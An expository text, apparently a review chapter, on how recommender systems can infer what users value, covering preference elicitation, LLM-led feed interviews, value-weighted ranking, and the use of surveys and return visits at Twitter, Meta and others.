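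Much therefore depends on what counts as a misunderstanding. If autoplay starts the next video before Maya notices that she could stop, an analyst might reasonably exclude that choice. If she is merely tired and enjoying herself, excluding it would be paternalistic. To limit this danger, Bernheim and Rangel ask for evidence of a failure to process information. They cite neuroscientific evidence that repeated use of addictive drugs disrupts how the brain forecasts rewards in response to drug-related cues. Discounting late-night scrolling on the same grounds would require comparable evidence about feeds. Bernheim and Rangel also regard young children's choices as inherently suspect, so a platform can't rely on very young users' choices alone.

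Sunstein's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020) allows more room for intervention. He starts from a working presumption that people's choices should be respected, but evidence about their welfare can overturn it, because people may choose ends that make their lives worse. If gossip damaged Maya's health, Sunstein could object to it even if she had made no identifiable mistake. His approach can give an answer where Bernheim and Rangel's method gives none, but it requires a view of what makes a life go well, and Maya and the platform may disagree about that.

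### A video, a feed, a habit and a process

Users can also endorse one aspect of a system and reject another. Maya's answers might look like this:

| What she is judging | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| An item | Was she glad to have seen this video? | Nearly always |
| A feed | Does she want this mix of videos? | She would like more music |
| A habit | Does she want to do this every night? | No |
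| A process of influence | Is she content for the system to learn from what she watches when tired? | No |

A user can approve of each item without approving of the habit. Suppose Maya watches 20 three-minute videos in an evening and gets 1 point of enjoyment from each. Lost sleep takes away 0.1 points for the first video, 0.2 for the second, and so on up to 2 for the twentieth. If the platform asks only how much she enjoyed each video, her answers total 20. The lost sleep takes away 21, so the evening is worth −1. If she had stopped after ten videos, it would have been worth 4.5.

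Participants in the studies described earlier judged different things. The Twitter users in the audit by Milli and colleagues judged single tweets, people who set limits on their phone use judged a habit, and the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok judged the platform's presence on campus. A platform can't use one of these judgements as evidence for another without further support.

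Someone can also endorse a process even if they dislike many of the items it produces. If Maya asked a music service to broaden her taste, she would expect to dislike some of the songs at first. A service that removed every song she disliked would be ignoring her request.

### Endorsed by the user, harmful to others

All five standards depend only on what the user thinks, so a feed could meet all of them and still harm other people. For example, the feed that Milli and colleagues built from Twitter users' own ratings did little to reduce attacks on the users' political opponents. Schuster and Lazar consider people who eagerly followed the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, hoping that it would stop the certification of the election. These people might have endorsed every post about it, but Schuster and Lazar argue that they would still have failed in a duty to their fellow citizens,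 to whom they owed a different kind of attention.

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) says that a user's utility can include concern for others, such as whether a site treats its sellers fairly. If Maya cares about the people in the gossip videos, her endorsement will partly reflect their interests. If she doesn't, a designer could add up the effects on everyone. If 2,000 pupils each gain 1 point from videos mocking a classmate, who loses 1,000, the total is positive and the designer would keep the videos. The paper warns that methods for combining preferences do not excuse designers from moral choices. Here, they would have to decide whether any number of amused viewers could justify the harm to one pupil.

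## How can a system ask users what they value?

Maya's viewing history doesn't show that she would rather find gossip dull, so a platform would have to ask her. Preference elicitation means finding out people's preferences by asking them questions, having them compare options or holding a conversation. The table lists six ways to do it.

| Method | Example | What an answer can show | What it can miss |
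|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | How many stars would you give this film? | How much she liked one item | Which of two five-star films she prefers |
| Survey on a single item | Do you want more posts like this? | Whether a click matched her wishes | Which feature of the post she had in mind |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of these two would you rather see? | How she orders the items | Whether she wants either |
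| Value questionnaire | How important is tradition to you? | Priorities that apply to every post | Whether she wants to read about them |
| Written instructions | Local news, but no weather alerts | Wishes that no menu includes | Anything she forgets to mention |
| Interview by a language model | Which area do you mean by "local"? | Details missing from her instructions | Whether a wish was hers or the interviewer's suggestion |

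Ratings and surveys cover one item at a time, so a system needs many answers and a model that generalises from them. Users can also state a value or give an instruction that applies to every item, but the system has to work out what it implies for each one.

Pairwise comparisons would have broken the ties in the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, but they require many answers. Each answer can at most halve the number of possible orders, so even a system that chooses its pairs perfectly may need 62 answers to sort 20 posts. Few people would answer that many questions to sort one feed, so a platform has to choose its questions carefully.

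### Choosing the next question

A common method is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the amount by which the answer should reduce the system's uncertainty. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. If one possibility has probability *p*, the uncertainty is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

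Suppose a new user of a news app is equally likely to want long investigations or quick headlines. The app can ask whether she finished a long article last week. If 90% of users who want investigations and 10% of those who want headlines would say yes, a yes makes it 90% likely that she wants investigations, and a no makes it 90% likely that she wants headlines. Either answer reduces the uncertainty about what she wants from 1 bit to H(0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits.

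If 60% of the first type and 40% of the second would say yes, the remaining uncertainty is H(0.6) = 0.97 bits and the gain is only 0.03 bits. The app would need at least 18 questions like this to learn as much as from the better one. The gain from each question also shrinks as the app learns. A second question as good as the first, answered independently, would add about 0.21 bits.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent formula, which takes the uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the system already knew the user's preferences. Suppose a system that wants to learn someone's taste in films asks for her favourite ice cream. It can't predict her answer, but knowing her taste in films wouldn't help, so the gain is zero. Several earlier methods left out the subtraction and looked only for questions with uncertain answers,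 so they could have chosen this one.

In BED-LLM, a language model writes descriptions of possible users and discards any that conflict with the answers so far. It then drafts several multiple-choice questions, estimates how each possible user would answer them, and asks the one it expects to reveal most about the user. Choudhury and colleagues tested this on 200 written profiles of people's taste in films. The system asked up to five questions and then recommended ten films. Its recommendations scored somewhat higher than those of a model simply told to ask informative questions. Choosing questions by uncertainty alone brought no improvement.

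In this test, a language model rather than real people played the users and rated the films. *Preference Construction* (2025) develops a related method that searches through whole sequences of questions, because the best first question may depend on what the system can ask next.

All these calculations assume that the user has a fixed preference and answers honestly. A model role-playing a written profile meets both conditions, but a person may not. Suppose 60% of headline readers, rather than 10%, say they finished a long article because they like to think of themselves as serious readers. After a yes, the app is 90% sure the user wants long investigations, but the true probability is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. And if the user makes up her mind only when asked, she had no earlier preference for the app to discover.

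Information gain also measures how much the system learns, not how much the feed improves. If the app would show both types of reader the same stories tonight, telling them apart doesn't improve the feed for either.

### Can people predict what they will like?

People usually give star ratings to things they have already seen. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied how people expected to rate films they had not seen. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens asked members on its home page whether they had seen a particular film and, if not, how they thought they would rate it. The researchers found 551 cases, from 277 members, in which a member predicted a rating and then gave the film a real one at least a day later. They compared the members' predictions with those of MovieLens's own recommender and of several models they trained themselves, including one that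 combined all the others.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| MovieLens's recommender | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

Members predicted their own ratings clearly better than any of the models. They also put more pairs of films in the right order, but their lead over the trained models on this measure could be due to chance. Adding a member's prediction to the combined model's inputs reduced its squared error by 26%.

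Chen and colleagues checked whether members had just remembered their predictions and repeated them as ratings. They used 238 films that members said they hadn't seen but had rated earlier, typically about four years before. The new predictions correlated at 0.67 with the old ratings, which they couldn't have influenced. The recommenders did as well as members or slightly better on these films, most of which were old and popular, with thousands of ratings to learn from. In the main sample, members' advantage over the recommenders was largest for films with few ratings, so a platform would gain most by asking about those films.

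A member's predictions about other films, even similar ones, did not detectably improve the model and could not replace her prediction about the film in question. A platform would therefore have to keep asking members about individual films.

The study shows that people can predict their own ratings, but Netflix found that a high rating doesn't always mean someone wants to watch the film tonight.

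### An interview about the feed

People who describe their ideal feed in writing tend to leave things out. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an interview by a language model would help. They recruited 400 Americans who used X and paid each of them $11 for about 40 minutes.

Every participant first described a feed in a text box with minimal instructions. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to describe it again in one of two ways. One group got another text box, with advice to consider the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel and what to leave out. The other group answered questions from GPT-5 about the feed's purpose, then its topics, then qualities such as tone. After each answer, they marked the preference as mild, ordinary or essential.

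The system built a feed from each description by filtering and scoring 10,000 to 20,000 real posts from Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders create feeds. Participants saw the top 20 posts from their two feeds side by side, in random order. They rated each post and then said which feed they preferred.

| Preference | Interview group | Guided text box group |
|---|---|---|
| Second feed | 48% | 33% |
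| Neither | 23% | 37% |
| First feed | 29% | 28% |

The interview group's preference for the second feed was statistically reliable, but the other group's was not. People in the interview group liked 56% of the posts in the second feed, compared with 50% in the first, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%. In a feed of 20 posts, that is about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked.

Simple questions produced some of the improvement. One participant asked for live sports updates, and the first feed was mostly about soccer. When the interviewer asked which leagues mattered, the participant named American football, baseball, basketball and mixed martial arts. Another wanted news about "my community", meaning northeast Ohio. These participants knew what they wanted but had forgotten to say it. They might have noticed the omission just as quickly by looking at the first feed and correcting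 their description, but the study did not test this.

Many of the people who preferred their first feed found the second repetitive or too narrow. A Star Wars fan got fewer Star Wars posts after the interview, probably because few were available and the extra conditions ruled out many of them. Popowski and colleagues also note that people sometimes answer questions they have no strong feelings about, and the system may then give a weak preference too much weight.

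People who had been interviewed rated the posts in their first feed lower than the other group did. Popowski and colleagues suggest that reflection made them more exacting, although the first feed may also have seemed worse because it appeared next to a better one. Participants often repeated or pasted in the interviewer's suggestions, so some of the preferences may have come from the model. They could also have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it. Since they judged both feeds immediately, the study can't show whether they would still prefer the second one a month later.

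### Setting weights on values

Instead of describing posts, users can say which values they want a feed to reflect. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a ranking on the 19 values in Schwartz's scheme. GPT-4o scores how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and every value has a weight between −1 and 1. The ranking uses a weighted sum like X's, with values in place of predicted actions:

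score = Σ (weight of value *i* × strength of value *i* in the post)

Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1 and tradition a weight of 0.5. A post that scores 5 for caring and 0 for tradition gets 5 points. A post that scores 3 for caring and 6 for tradition gets 3 + (0.5 × 6) = 6 points and ranks higher, although caring matters more to the user and the first post expresses more of it.

In the first experiment, 141 X users completed a 57-item questionnaire about what matters to them in life. The researchers then re-ranked posts from each person's "For You" feed by that person's most important values, one value at a time. They showed the top 20 re-ranked posts beside the top 20 in X's order, without labels, and asked which feed contained more content reflecting the value. Participants chose correctly 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right about 90% of the time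 when the value was caring and 62% when it was independent action, but did no better than chance for the value of not upsetting others.

In the second experiment, 250 users set the weights themselves with sliders while watching the effect on their feed. Some could adjust only one slider, others up to two, three, four or five, and the rest all 19. In four further rounds with new posts, participants tried to pick out the feed that followed their settings. People who had changed one slider succeeded 72.6% of the time, and those who had changed more than one, 61.5%. If we assume that people either recognised their feed or guessed, they recognised it in about 45% of rounds after changing one slider and 23% after changing several. Recognition did not fall much further as people changed more sliders.

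Mixed scores like the one in the example may explain the drop, because a feed that balances several values may not contain much of any one of them. A user who can't recognise the effect of her settings will also have trouble noticing that they are wrong.

Neither experiment asked which feed people would rather read, so the results are about recognition rather than preference. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that feeds people built with all 19 sliders had almost no correlation with X's order (0.06). This is a large change, but a random shuffle would also give a correlation of about zero.

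Among the 47 people who could use every slider, the settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with their questionnaire answers. What people value in life is therefore only a rough guide to what they want in a feed. Someone may care deeply about her family's safety but not want to read about burglaries. Epstein and colleagues found a mismatch between users' general values and the posts X promoted, but users may not want a feed that matches those values exactly.

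### A library of 78 values

A list of 19 values may not include the one a user has in mind. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2026) collected 145 values from six published lists, some about life in general and others about online communities. They dropped those that a model could not judge from a single post and merged those that usually appeared together, which left 78. A browser extension lets people raise or lower the weight of any of these values and re-ranks their X feed within about ten seconds. In a check on 12 of the values, the model agreed with human raters 81% of the time about whether a post expressed the value at all.

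The researchers first interviewed 12 people, who each tried one of the six lists and then the full library. Ten preferred the library, but everyone used it second, when they already knew how the extension worked.

In an experiment with 257 people, 44 got the full library and the others got a single list. When asked what was missing, people with a single list named values in 84 answers, and the library had a counterpart for 55 of them. Even the least popular value in the library was used by 32% of those who had access to it. The library covers more of what people ask for, as expected from a longer list. The experiment did not measure whether the library gave people better feeds.

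It did show how much an answer can depend on the other options. People who saw "Equality" on a short list gave it an average weight of 0.50, while those who saw the full library of 78 values gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the second group found more precise alternatives, such as "Tolerance" or "Broadminded". But that group may also have paid less attention to each value. They set weights for an average of about 38 values in a session of roughly 20 minutes that included installing the extension, so they can't have thought for long about most of them.

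The starting screen may also have influenced people's choices. It offered five values, including "Knowledge, informativeness", which 89% of people set, more than any other value in the library. Many would probably have chosen it anyway, but a designer who picks the first five values has some influence over the resulting feeds.

### Who answers?

MovieLens members ignored 98.8% of the 3 million questions about unseen films. Each member saw about 134 of these questions on average, so it was reasonable to ignore most of them. About one member in seven made at least one prediction, but the questions provided no information about what the other members expected.

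A low response rate would matter less if the people who answered were like those who didn't. Suppose 80% of an app's users are happy with their feed, and 1% of happy users and 4% of unhappy users answer a survey. Out of every 1,000 users, 8 happy and 8 unhappy people respond, so the survey results suggest that half the app's users are unhappy when the true figure is 20%.

People are also more likely to rate films they expect to like. MovieLens members later rated 10.2% of the films they had expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had expected to give one star. This is mainly because people watch what they expect to enjoy, so the site collects little evidence about what they avoid.

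A platform can partly correct for uneven response rates by giving more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond. Chen and colleagues did this for their main comparison, and members still predicted their own ratings better than the recommenders did. The correction works only if people who look alike in the data respond at the same rate whatever their answer would be. In the survey example, the app would need some other sign of who is unhappy, such as falling use.

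Participants in the feed experiments were paid, so the results don't show who would use these tools without payment. Participants reported little frustration with the interview, but they had agreed to spend 40 minutes on the study. Even with payment, 36 of the 194 people who began the first experiment on Schwartz's values gave incomplete responses. On a real platform, the people most willing to set 19 sliders may be those who already think hard about what they read. For everyone else, the platform would have to predict the answers from those of other users or fall back on engagement.

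### Does asking people narrow what they see?

The researchers behind all three feed tools worry that people will use them to shut out opposing views, but none of them measured whether this happens. The earlier studies had different results. Ranking by stated preferences removed opponents' posts in the Twitter audit, but the feeds that Kim and colleagues' interviewees arranged stayed politically mixed.

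The tools may make the problem worse because they score each post separately. Kolluri and colleagues left "Diversity of Content" out of their library because no single post can have it, and Popowski and colleagues' system could not balance different kinds of content. A user who sincerely asked to hear both sides of every argument could not get that from either tool. If her feed became one-sided, that would not show that she wanted it to be.

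Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can raise or lower a value compared with other users. This would keep some opposing views in every feed, but it would also overrule people who had clearly said what they wanted. A platform would therefore need to justify the limit on grounds other than those people's preferences, such as preventing harm to others. A less intrusive step would be to ask users what mixture they want and choose posts as a set to match it.

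## How can behaviour and stated judgements be combined into one objective?

Facebook asks some viewers of Reels, its short-video feed, how well a video matches their interests. It receives thousands of answers a day, far fewer than the clicks, likes and viewing times the app records, and almost none of the videos a user might see next are ones she has been surveyed about. Designers therefore use the few judgements available to estimate how much each kind of behaviour reveals about user value. X's engineers set the weights in its formula by hand, but a platform can also learn them from a signal it trusts.

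### One trusted click

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, developed a way to combine behaviour and stated judgements at Twitter. They treat whether a user values a post as a hidden variable, which the platform can't observe. They then choose an "anchor", an action with a fairly clear meaning. They used the "See less often" button, assuming that users never press it on posts they value. The method calculates the probability that a user values a post, given everything she did with it. A recommender can then aim for posts where this probability is high, instead of maximising a weighted sum of user actions.

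A simplified case with invented figures shows how the anchor works. Suppose users value half of all posts and press "See less often" on 1% of them. All the presses fall on the unvalued half, so users press the button on 2% of the posts they don't value. If that rate is the same whatever else they did with the post, then for any action

share valued = 1 − (press rate after that action ÷ 2%)

If users press the button on 0.8% of the posts they reply to, 60% of those posts are valued. If they press it on 0.2% of the posts they retweet, 90% of those are valued. Engineers can therefore infer from the button presses that a retweet is better evidence of value than a reply, without having to decide this themselves.

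The figure of one half is a guess, but it has little effect on the ranking. If users valued three-quarters of all posts, they would press the button on 4% of those they didn't value, and the two shares would become 80% and 95%, with retweets still ranking higher.

It is more of a problem that the press rate does depend on what else people did, because they often open a post before they decide to reject it. The full method allows for this and makes three assumptions:

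- The anchor carries some information about value, whatever else the user did.
- The anchor does not influence any of the other recorded actions. This is plausible if pressing the button is usually the last thing a user does with a post.
- Once a user has pressed the button, knowing whether she opened the post first reveals nothing more about whether she values it.

The researchers also need to know how often people open posts they value and posts they don't. They estimated this for notifications that recommend a tweet, by comparing those Twitter sent at random with those its algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. If users opened 10% of the random notifications and 25% of the chosen ones (invented figures again), they must open 10% of those they don't value and 40% of those they do.

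Suppose users don't value 500 of 1,000 chosen notifications, and they open 50 of those 500. If they press "See less often" on five of the opened notifications and five of the 450 unopened ones, the press rate is 10% for the opened group and about 1% for the unopened group. Users have to open a tweet to reply to it, so 10% is the right rate to use for replies. If users press the button on 0.8% of the tweets they reply to, then 8% of those tweets are unvalued and 92% are valued, rather than the 60% implied by the 2% press rate across all 500.

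Milli and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the estimates and the recorded behaviour determine a single probability of value for each combination of actions. They acknowledge that the comparison with random notifications is rough. If engineers had trained the algorithm to get clicks, people would open more of its notifications for reasons unrelated to value.

### What the model learned at Twitter

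The researchers fitted the model to three days of notification data from millions of users. The table shows, for some of the actions, the probability that a user who took the action valued the tweet. The middle column comes from a version of the model that ignored the link between opening a notification and pressing the button.

| Action | Link ignored | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification inside the app | 0.32 | 0.65 |
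| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watched the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Clicked a link in the tweet | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Liked | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeted | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 20 seconds | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Quoted it | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The starting probability was 0.5, so most actions count as evidence against value in the middle column's version. An even simpler version, which assumed that the actions were unrelated once value was known, gave mostly negative probabilities. The simplified formula gives a negative probability when the press rate after an action is higher than the rate for unvalued posts. If those rates were 3% and 2%, the result would be 1 − 3/2 = −50%.

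The full model also learned from combinations of actions. The probability of value was 0.91 if a user opened a notification from her home screen and then spent a long time on Twitter, but only 0.64 if she clicked the notification inside the app and then spent a long time there, presumably because she was already using Twitter. A weighted sum would add the same amount for the long stay in both cases.

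Milli and colleagues judged the model by whether its results made sense, such as whether a like counted for more than a click. They did not use engagement figures because they wanted a measure that could differ from engagement. But they had already rejected two versions for giving implausible results, so it is unsurprising that the one they kept gives plausible ones. They list stronger tests, such as comparing the model's estimates with survey answers or checking whether users complain less after the platform adopts it, but report neither.

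An anchor can fail because few people use it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Most of these platforms found that at most a few per cent of users used any ranking control other than the follow button. At Facebook, people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. If the people who press "See less often" have unusual tastes, the model learns what their actions mean and applies that meaning to everyone's. Some users also press such buttons to harm an author or a cause they oppose.

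Angry replies are a particular problem because people who reply in anger may feel they have dealt with the tweet and not press the button. Suppose they press it on only 2% of the unvalued tweets they reply to, rather than the 10% the model assumes. If they pressed it on 0.8% of all the tweets they replied to, 40% of those tweets would be unvalued, but the model would estimate 8%. It would treat angry replies as signs of value, just as a formula with a large weight on replies does.

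The choice of anchor also determines what "value" means. If the anchor is the "See less often" button, Maya may never press it at 11 p.m., even though she wishes she found gossip dull. The model would then estimate that she values her gossip videos.

### Predicting survey answers for everyone

Platforms can survey a random sample of viewers instead of relying on those who choose to press a button. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items. YouTube and Facebook, among others, train models on the answers to predict what every user would say about every candidate item. The ranking formula can then combine these predicted answers with predicted clicks and likes.

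Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system that combines engagement with survey answers. After some videos, Meta asks a random sample of viewers "To what extent does this video match your interests?" on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers weight the answers to correct for who responds and convert each one to yes or no. They then train a small model to predict the answer from the main ranking model's engagement predictions and features of the video and the user. The ranking system modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one. Meta also uses the predictions earlier, when it gathers candidate videos.

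| Measure | Earlier rules based on engagement | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were correct | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Predicted matches that users confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Real matches that the system found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Based on these figures, about 39% of the answers counted as matches. A rule that predicted "no match" for every video would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's earlier rules. The survey model is clearly better, although more than a third of the matches it predicts are wrong.

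Other platforms have found answers hard to predict too. One reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If both are normally distributed, a model this weak puts two posts in the right order about 56% of the time. It can still be useful when there are many posts to choose from. Out of 1,000 posts, the one the model scores highest would be about 0.65 standard deviations better than average, compared with 3.2 for the post that is actually best.

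*Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) treats behavioural signs of satisfaction with short videos as unreliable and trains a model to estimate how uncertain they are. It then uses questionnaires to check whether the estimated uncertainty is high where behaviour and users' answers disagree. *USM* (2024) uses in-feed surveys mainly to detect bad experiences, because users give so little negative feedback that algorithms tend to neglect it.

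A survey model can only be as good as its question. Workshop participants found that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often got quite different answers. They also had trouble getting ratings below 4 on five-point scales, since people readily say that something was worth their time. YouTube once addressed this by offering the answers "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

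A company can also present its own judgement as its users' by choosing which question to ask them. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial change.

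Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys as a check on engagement rather than as a target. A platform could check whether past changes that raised engagement also raised survey scores. If they usually did, it could keep using its plentiful behavioural data. If they usually lowered the scores, it should rely on engagement less. This comparison needs far fewer survey answers than predicting how each user feels about each video. A platform that ranks by predicted answers would do well to use a different question for the check, because optimising for a question makes its answers less informative.

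### Using return visits to separate impulse from lasting value

People sometimes open apps on impulse, but Kleinberg and colleagues treat each visit as a considered choice. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) try to separate impulsive visits from considered ones by their timing. They assume that any effect a session has on impulsive visits fades quickly, while the effect of a useful session lasts longer.

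They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use similar models for earthquakes and aftershocks. A user's rate of visits at any moment is

base rate + Σ (*a*₁*b*₁e^(−*b*₁*t*) + *a*₂*b*₂e^(−*b*₂*t*))

where the sum covers all her past sessions and *t* is the time since each one. The number of extra visits a session directly causes is *a*₁ through impulse and *a*₂ through lasting value. The effects fade at speeds *b*₁ and *b*₂, and *b*₁ is the larger.

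The table compares two sessions, using fading speeds of 4 and 1 from the paper's simulations and treating the unit of time as a day. The moreish session has invented values of *a*₁ = 0.4 and *a*₂ = 0.1, and the useful session swaps them.

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day, moreish session | Extra visits per day, useful session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
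| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The moreish session and the useful one each directly cause half an extra visit on average, so counting visits would not tell them apart. The moreish session brings the user back within hours, while the useful one has more effect after a day or two.

The system describes each user by two sets of tastes, one impulsive and one lasting. It estimates both sets, and how quickly the effect of each fades, by finding the values that make her recorded visits most likely. It then ranks items by her lasting tastes alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the system can recover both sets from enough data if three conditions hold. The two effects must fade at different speeds, and the user's sessions must be varied enough to measure her response to every feature of the content. What the platform shows her must also not depend on when she visited before, which rules out almost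 any feed that learns from a user's history.

The paper tests the method only on simulated users who behave as the model assumes. The method recovered both sets of tastes well when impulse faded much faster than lasting value, and badly when the two faded at the same speed. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that much data. The paper suggests pooling data from people who behave alike, but the platform would then learn about the group rather than the individual.

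Habit is a more basic problem because the model leaves out long-term addictive use, and Allcott and colleagues found that social media use is partly habitual. If habit brings Maya back every evening for months, the method will count the habit's slowly fading effect as lasting value. People also return because their friends are there, like the students who used TikTok but would have paid for everyone to leave it together.

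A user may also stay away because a visit went well. Someone who finds a clear video on how to pair her AirPods has no reason to come back the next day, whereas a vague video might bring her back to search again. The method would then wrongly rank the vague video above the clear one.

Even if the model is right, a platform could misuse it by maximising the number of visits. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform could do this with content moreish enough to keep bringing people back on impulse. They use return visits only to estimate what users value, not as the goal.

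### Short-term signs of long-term value

A platform can't wait a year to find out whether a video was worth recommending. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can pursue an objective:

- the ranking formula, which uses predictions about single items
- tests before a launch, which usually last a week or two
- comparisons over 6 to 12 months with users who did not get a team's new features
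- goals for the whole company, such as daily users or revenue

Judgements that are collected too slowly or too rarely for the ranking formula can still affect the feed at another level. For example, a company could refuse to launch a change that lowers survey scores, even if its ranking formula uses only engagement.

Short tests can mislead, though. When Facebook removed some of its penalties for low-quality content for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Workshop participants also disagreed about how to find the weights that would keep the most users in the long run. Experiments have to be large and long, so a platform can try only a few sets of weights. Past data cover many more cases, but people who comment a lot may differ from other users in ways that also affect whether they stay.

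Surveys of people's overall satisfaction with a platform need many answers to detect the effect of a ranking change. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A platform would need about 6,300 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01. A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people, since an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest.

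For these reasons, platforms look for quick signals that predict whether people will stay. The workshop's participants generally thought that actions that took more effort or intention were better signals, such as a long comment rather than a short one, or saving an item for later. Pinterest, where people save pictures and ideas as "Pins", looks at whether users go back to what they saved. *Save, Revisit, Retain*, by Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, treats this as a key sign that users will keep coming back. On the day after saving a Pin, 19.5% of users saw it again and 7.7% tapped on it. By the ninth day, these figures had fallen to 8.7% and 1.6%.

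Users who returned to a Pin sooner were active on more days in the following month. This may only be because keen users do more of everything, so it does not show that encouraging people to revisit their Pins would make them stay. Still, returning to a saved recipe is better evidence of value than pausing on a new one, because the user has chosen it twice.

Netflix has a similar problem with notifications, which can bring members back right away but lead them to opt out if there are too many. thenote.app's *Thinking Fast & Slow for a Personalized Notification System* reports that the company added a "slow" policy to balance short-term engagement against members' long-term experience.

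In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues ask people whether they will return. From December 2024 to January 2025, Meta asked users in 18 countries one of three questions after a video: whether it was worth their time, whether it matched their interests, or how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like it. The researchers tested whether each answer helped to predict who would come back the next day.

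| Information used | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little recorded activity |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus match with interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Plus likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. The researchers trained a model to predict answers to it and used the predictions to adjust each video's score. If the predicted probability of a positive answer, *p*, is above 0.76, the score gets a fixed boost. If *p* is below 0.38, the score falls by an amount proportional to 0.38 − *p*. Between these limits the score doesn't change, because the prediction is too uncertain. The lower limit is fairly lenient, so about four in ten demotions will be mistakes.

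The question predicts returns well partly because it asks users how likely they are to return. Someone who opens the app every day can truthfully answer "very likely" after almost any video. Maya would probably give the same answer about gossip, since she knows she will watch it again tomorrow night, even though she wishes she wouldn't. The question measures what a user expects to do, which is useful to a company that wants her back, but not whether she wants to do it. Bakhshi and colleagues also caution that predicting next-day returns does not establish longer-run value to users.

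### Inferring motives with a language model

Each of these methods uses numbers to represent the link between behaviour and value. A language model can instead suggest, in words, why someone acts as she does. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, built a system that does this from screenshots of people's computers:

1. One model transcribes the screenshots and describes what the user did, without interpreting it.
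2. A second model looks for actions from the same day that form a pattern or conflict with one another, and suggests a motive that would explain them. The same action can support several motives.
3. The second model does the same with the motives from different days, to find those that recur.

One participant checked Instagram likes, programming contest rankings and his peers' salaries. He knew he did all three but had never connected them. The system linked them and inferred that he often judged himself by external measures.

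Nine people rated statements about themselves from this system and from an earlier one that mostly reported facts and preferences. On a scale from −3 to 3, the new statements averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who the person was, compared with −0.37 for the earlier ones. The new statements scored lower for accuracy, at 1.30 compared with 1.72. This difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real loss of accuracy.

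People also tend to accept vague descriptions of their personality as accurate. One participant endorsed a statement that he or she pursued many commitments without a single clear focus, which is true of many people. A harder test would be whether participants could tell statements written about them from those written about someone else.

In a second study, 12 other people rated tasks that an AI assistant offered to do for them. When the assistant used the inferred motives, its suggestions scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing people's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 when it had information only about the task. The two kinds of suggestion were equally useful for the task itself.

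Zhao and colleagues propose using such motives in social media feeds but have not tested this. If the system found that someone often compared herself with her peers, for example, a filter could move down posts that boast about achievements. A click-based system might move them up, because she can't help reading them.

The system could distinguish between some of Brown's six explanations for watching a video for twelve seconds. If Maya closes a gossip video, searches for how to stop scrolling at night and then sets an alarm, the three actions together reveal much more than the viewing time alone. But a model can also infer too much from the behaviour it records. One participant found some of the statements "dramatized". Another, who was recorded during spring break, did not recognise herself in the result.

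The most serious errors were about what was good for people. The system identified that one man's cooking with friends took time from his research, and treated this as a problem. He briefly wondered whether he cooked too much, then decided that the two did compete for his time but that this was fine. A feed that acted on the system's conclusion without telling him might have hidden recipes and shown him advice on productivity. He might have read the advice, in which case his clicks would not have revealed the mistake.

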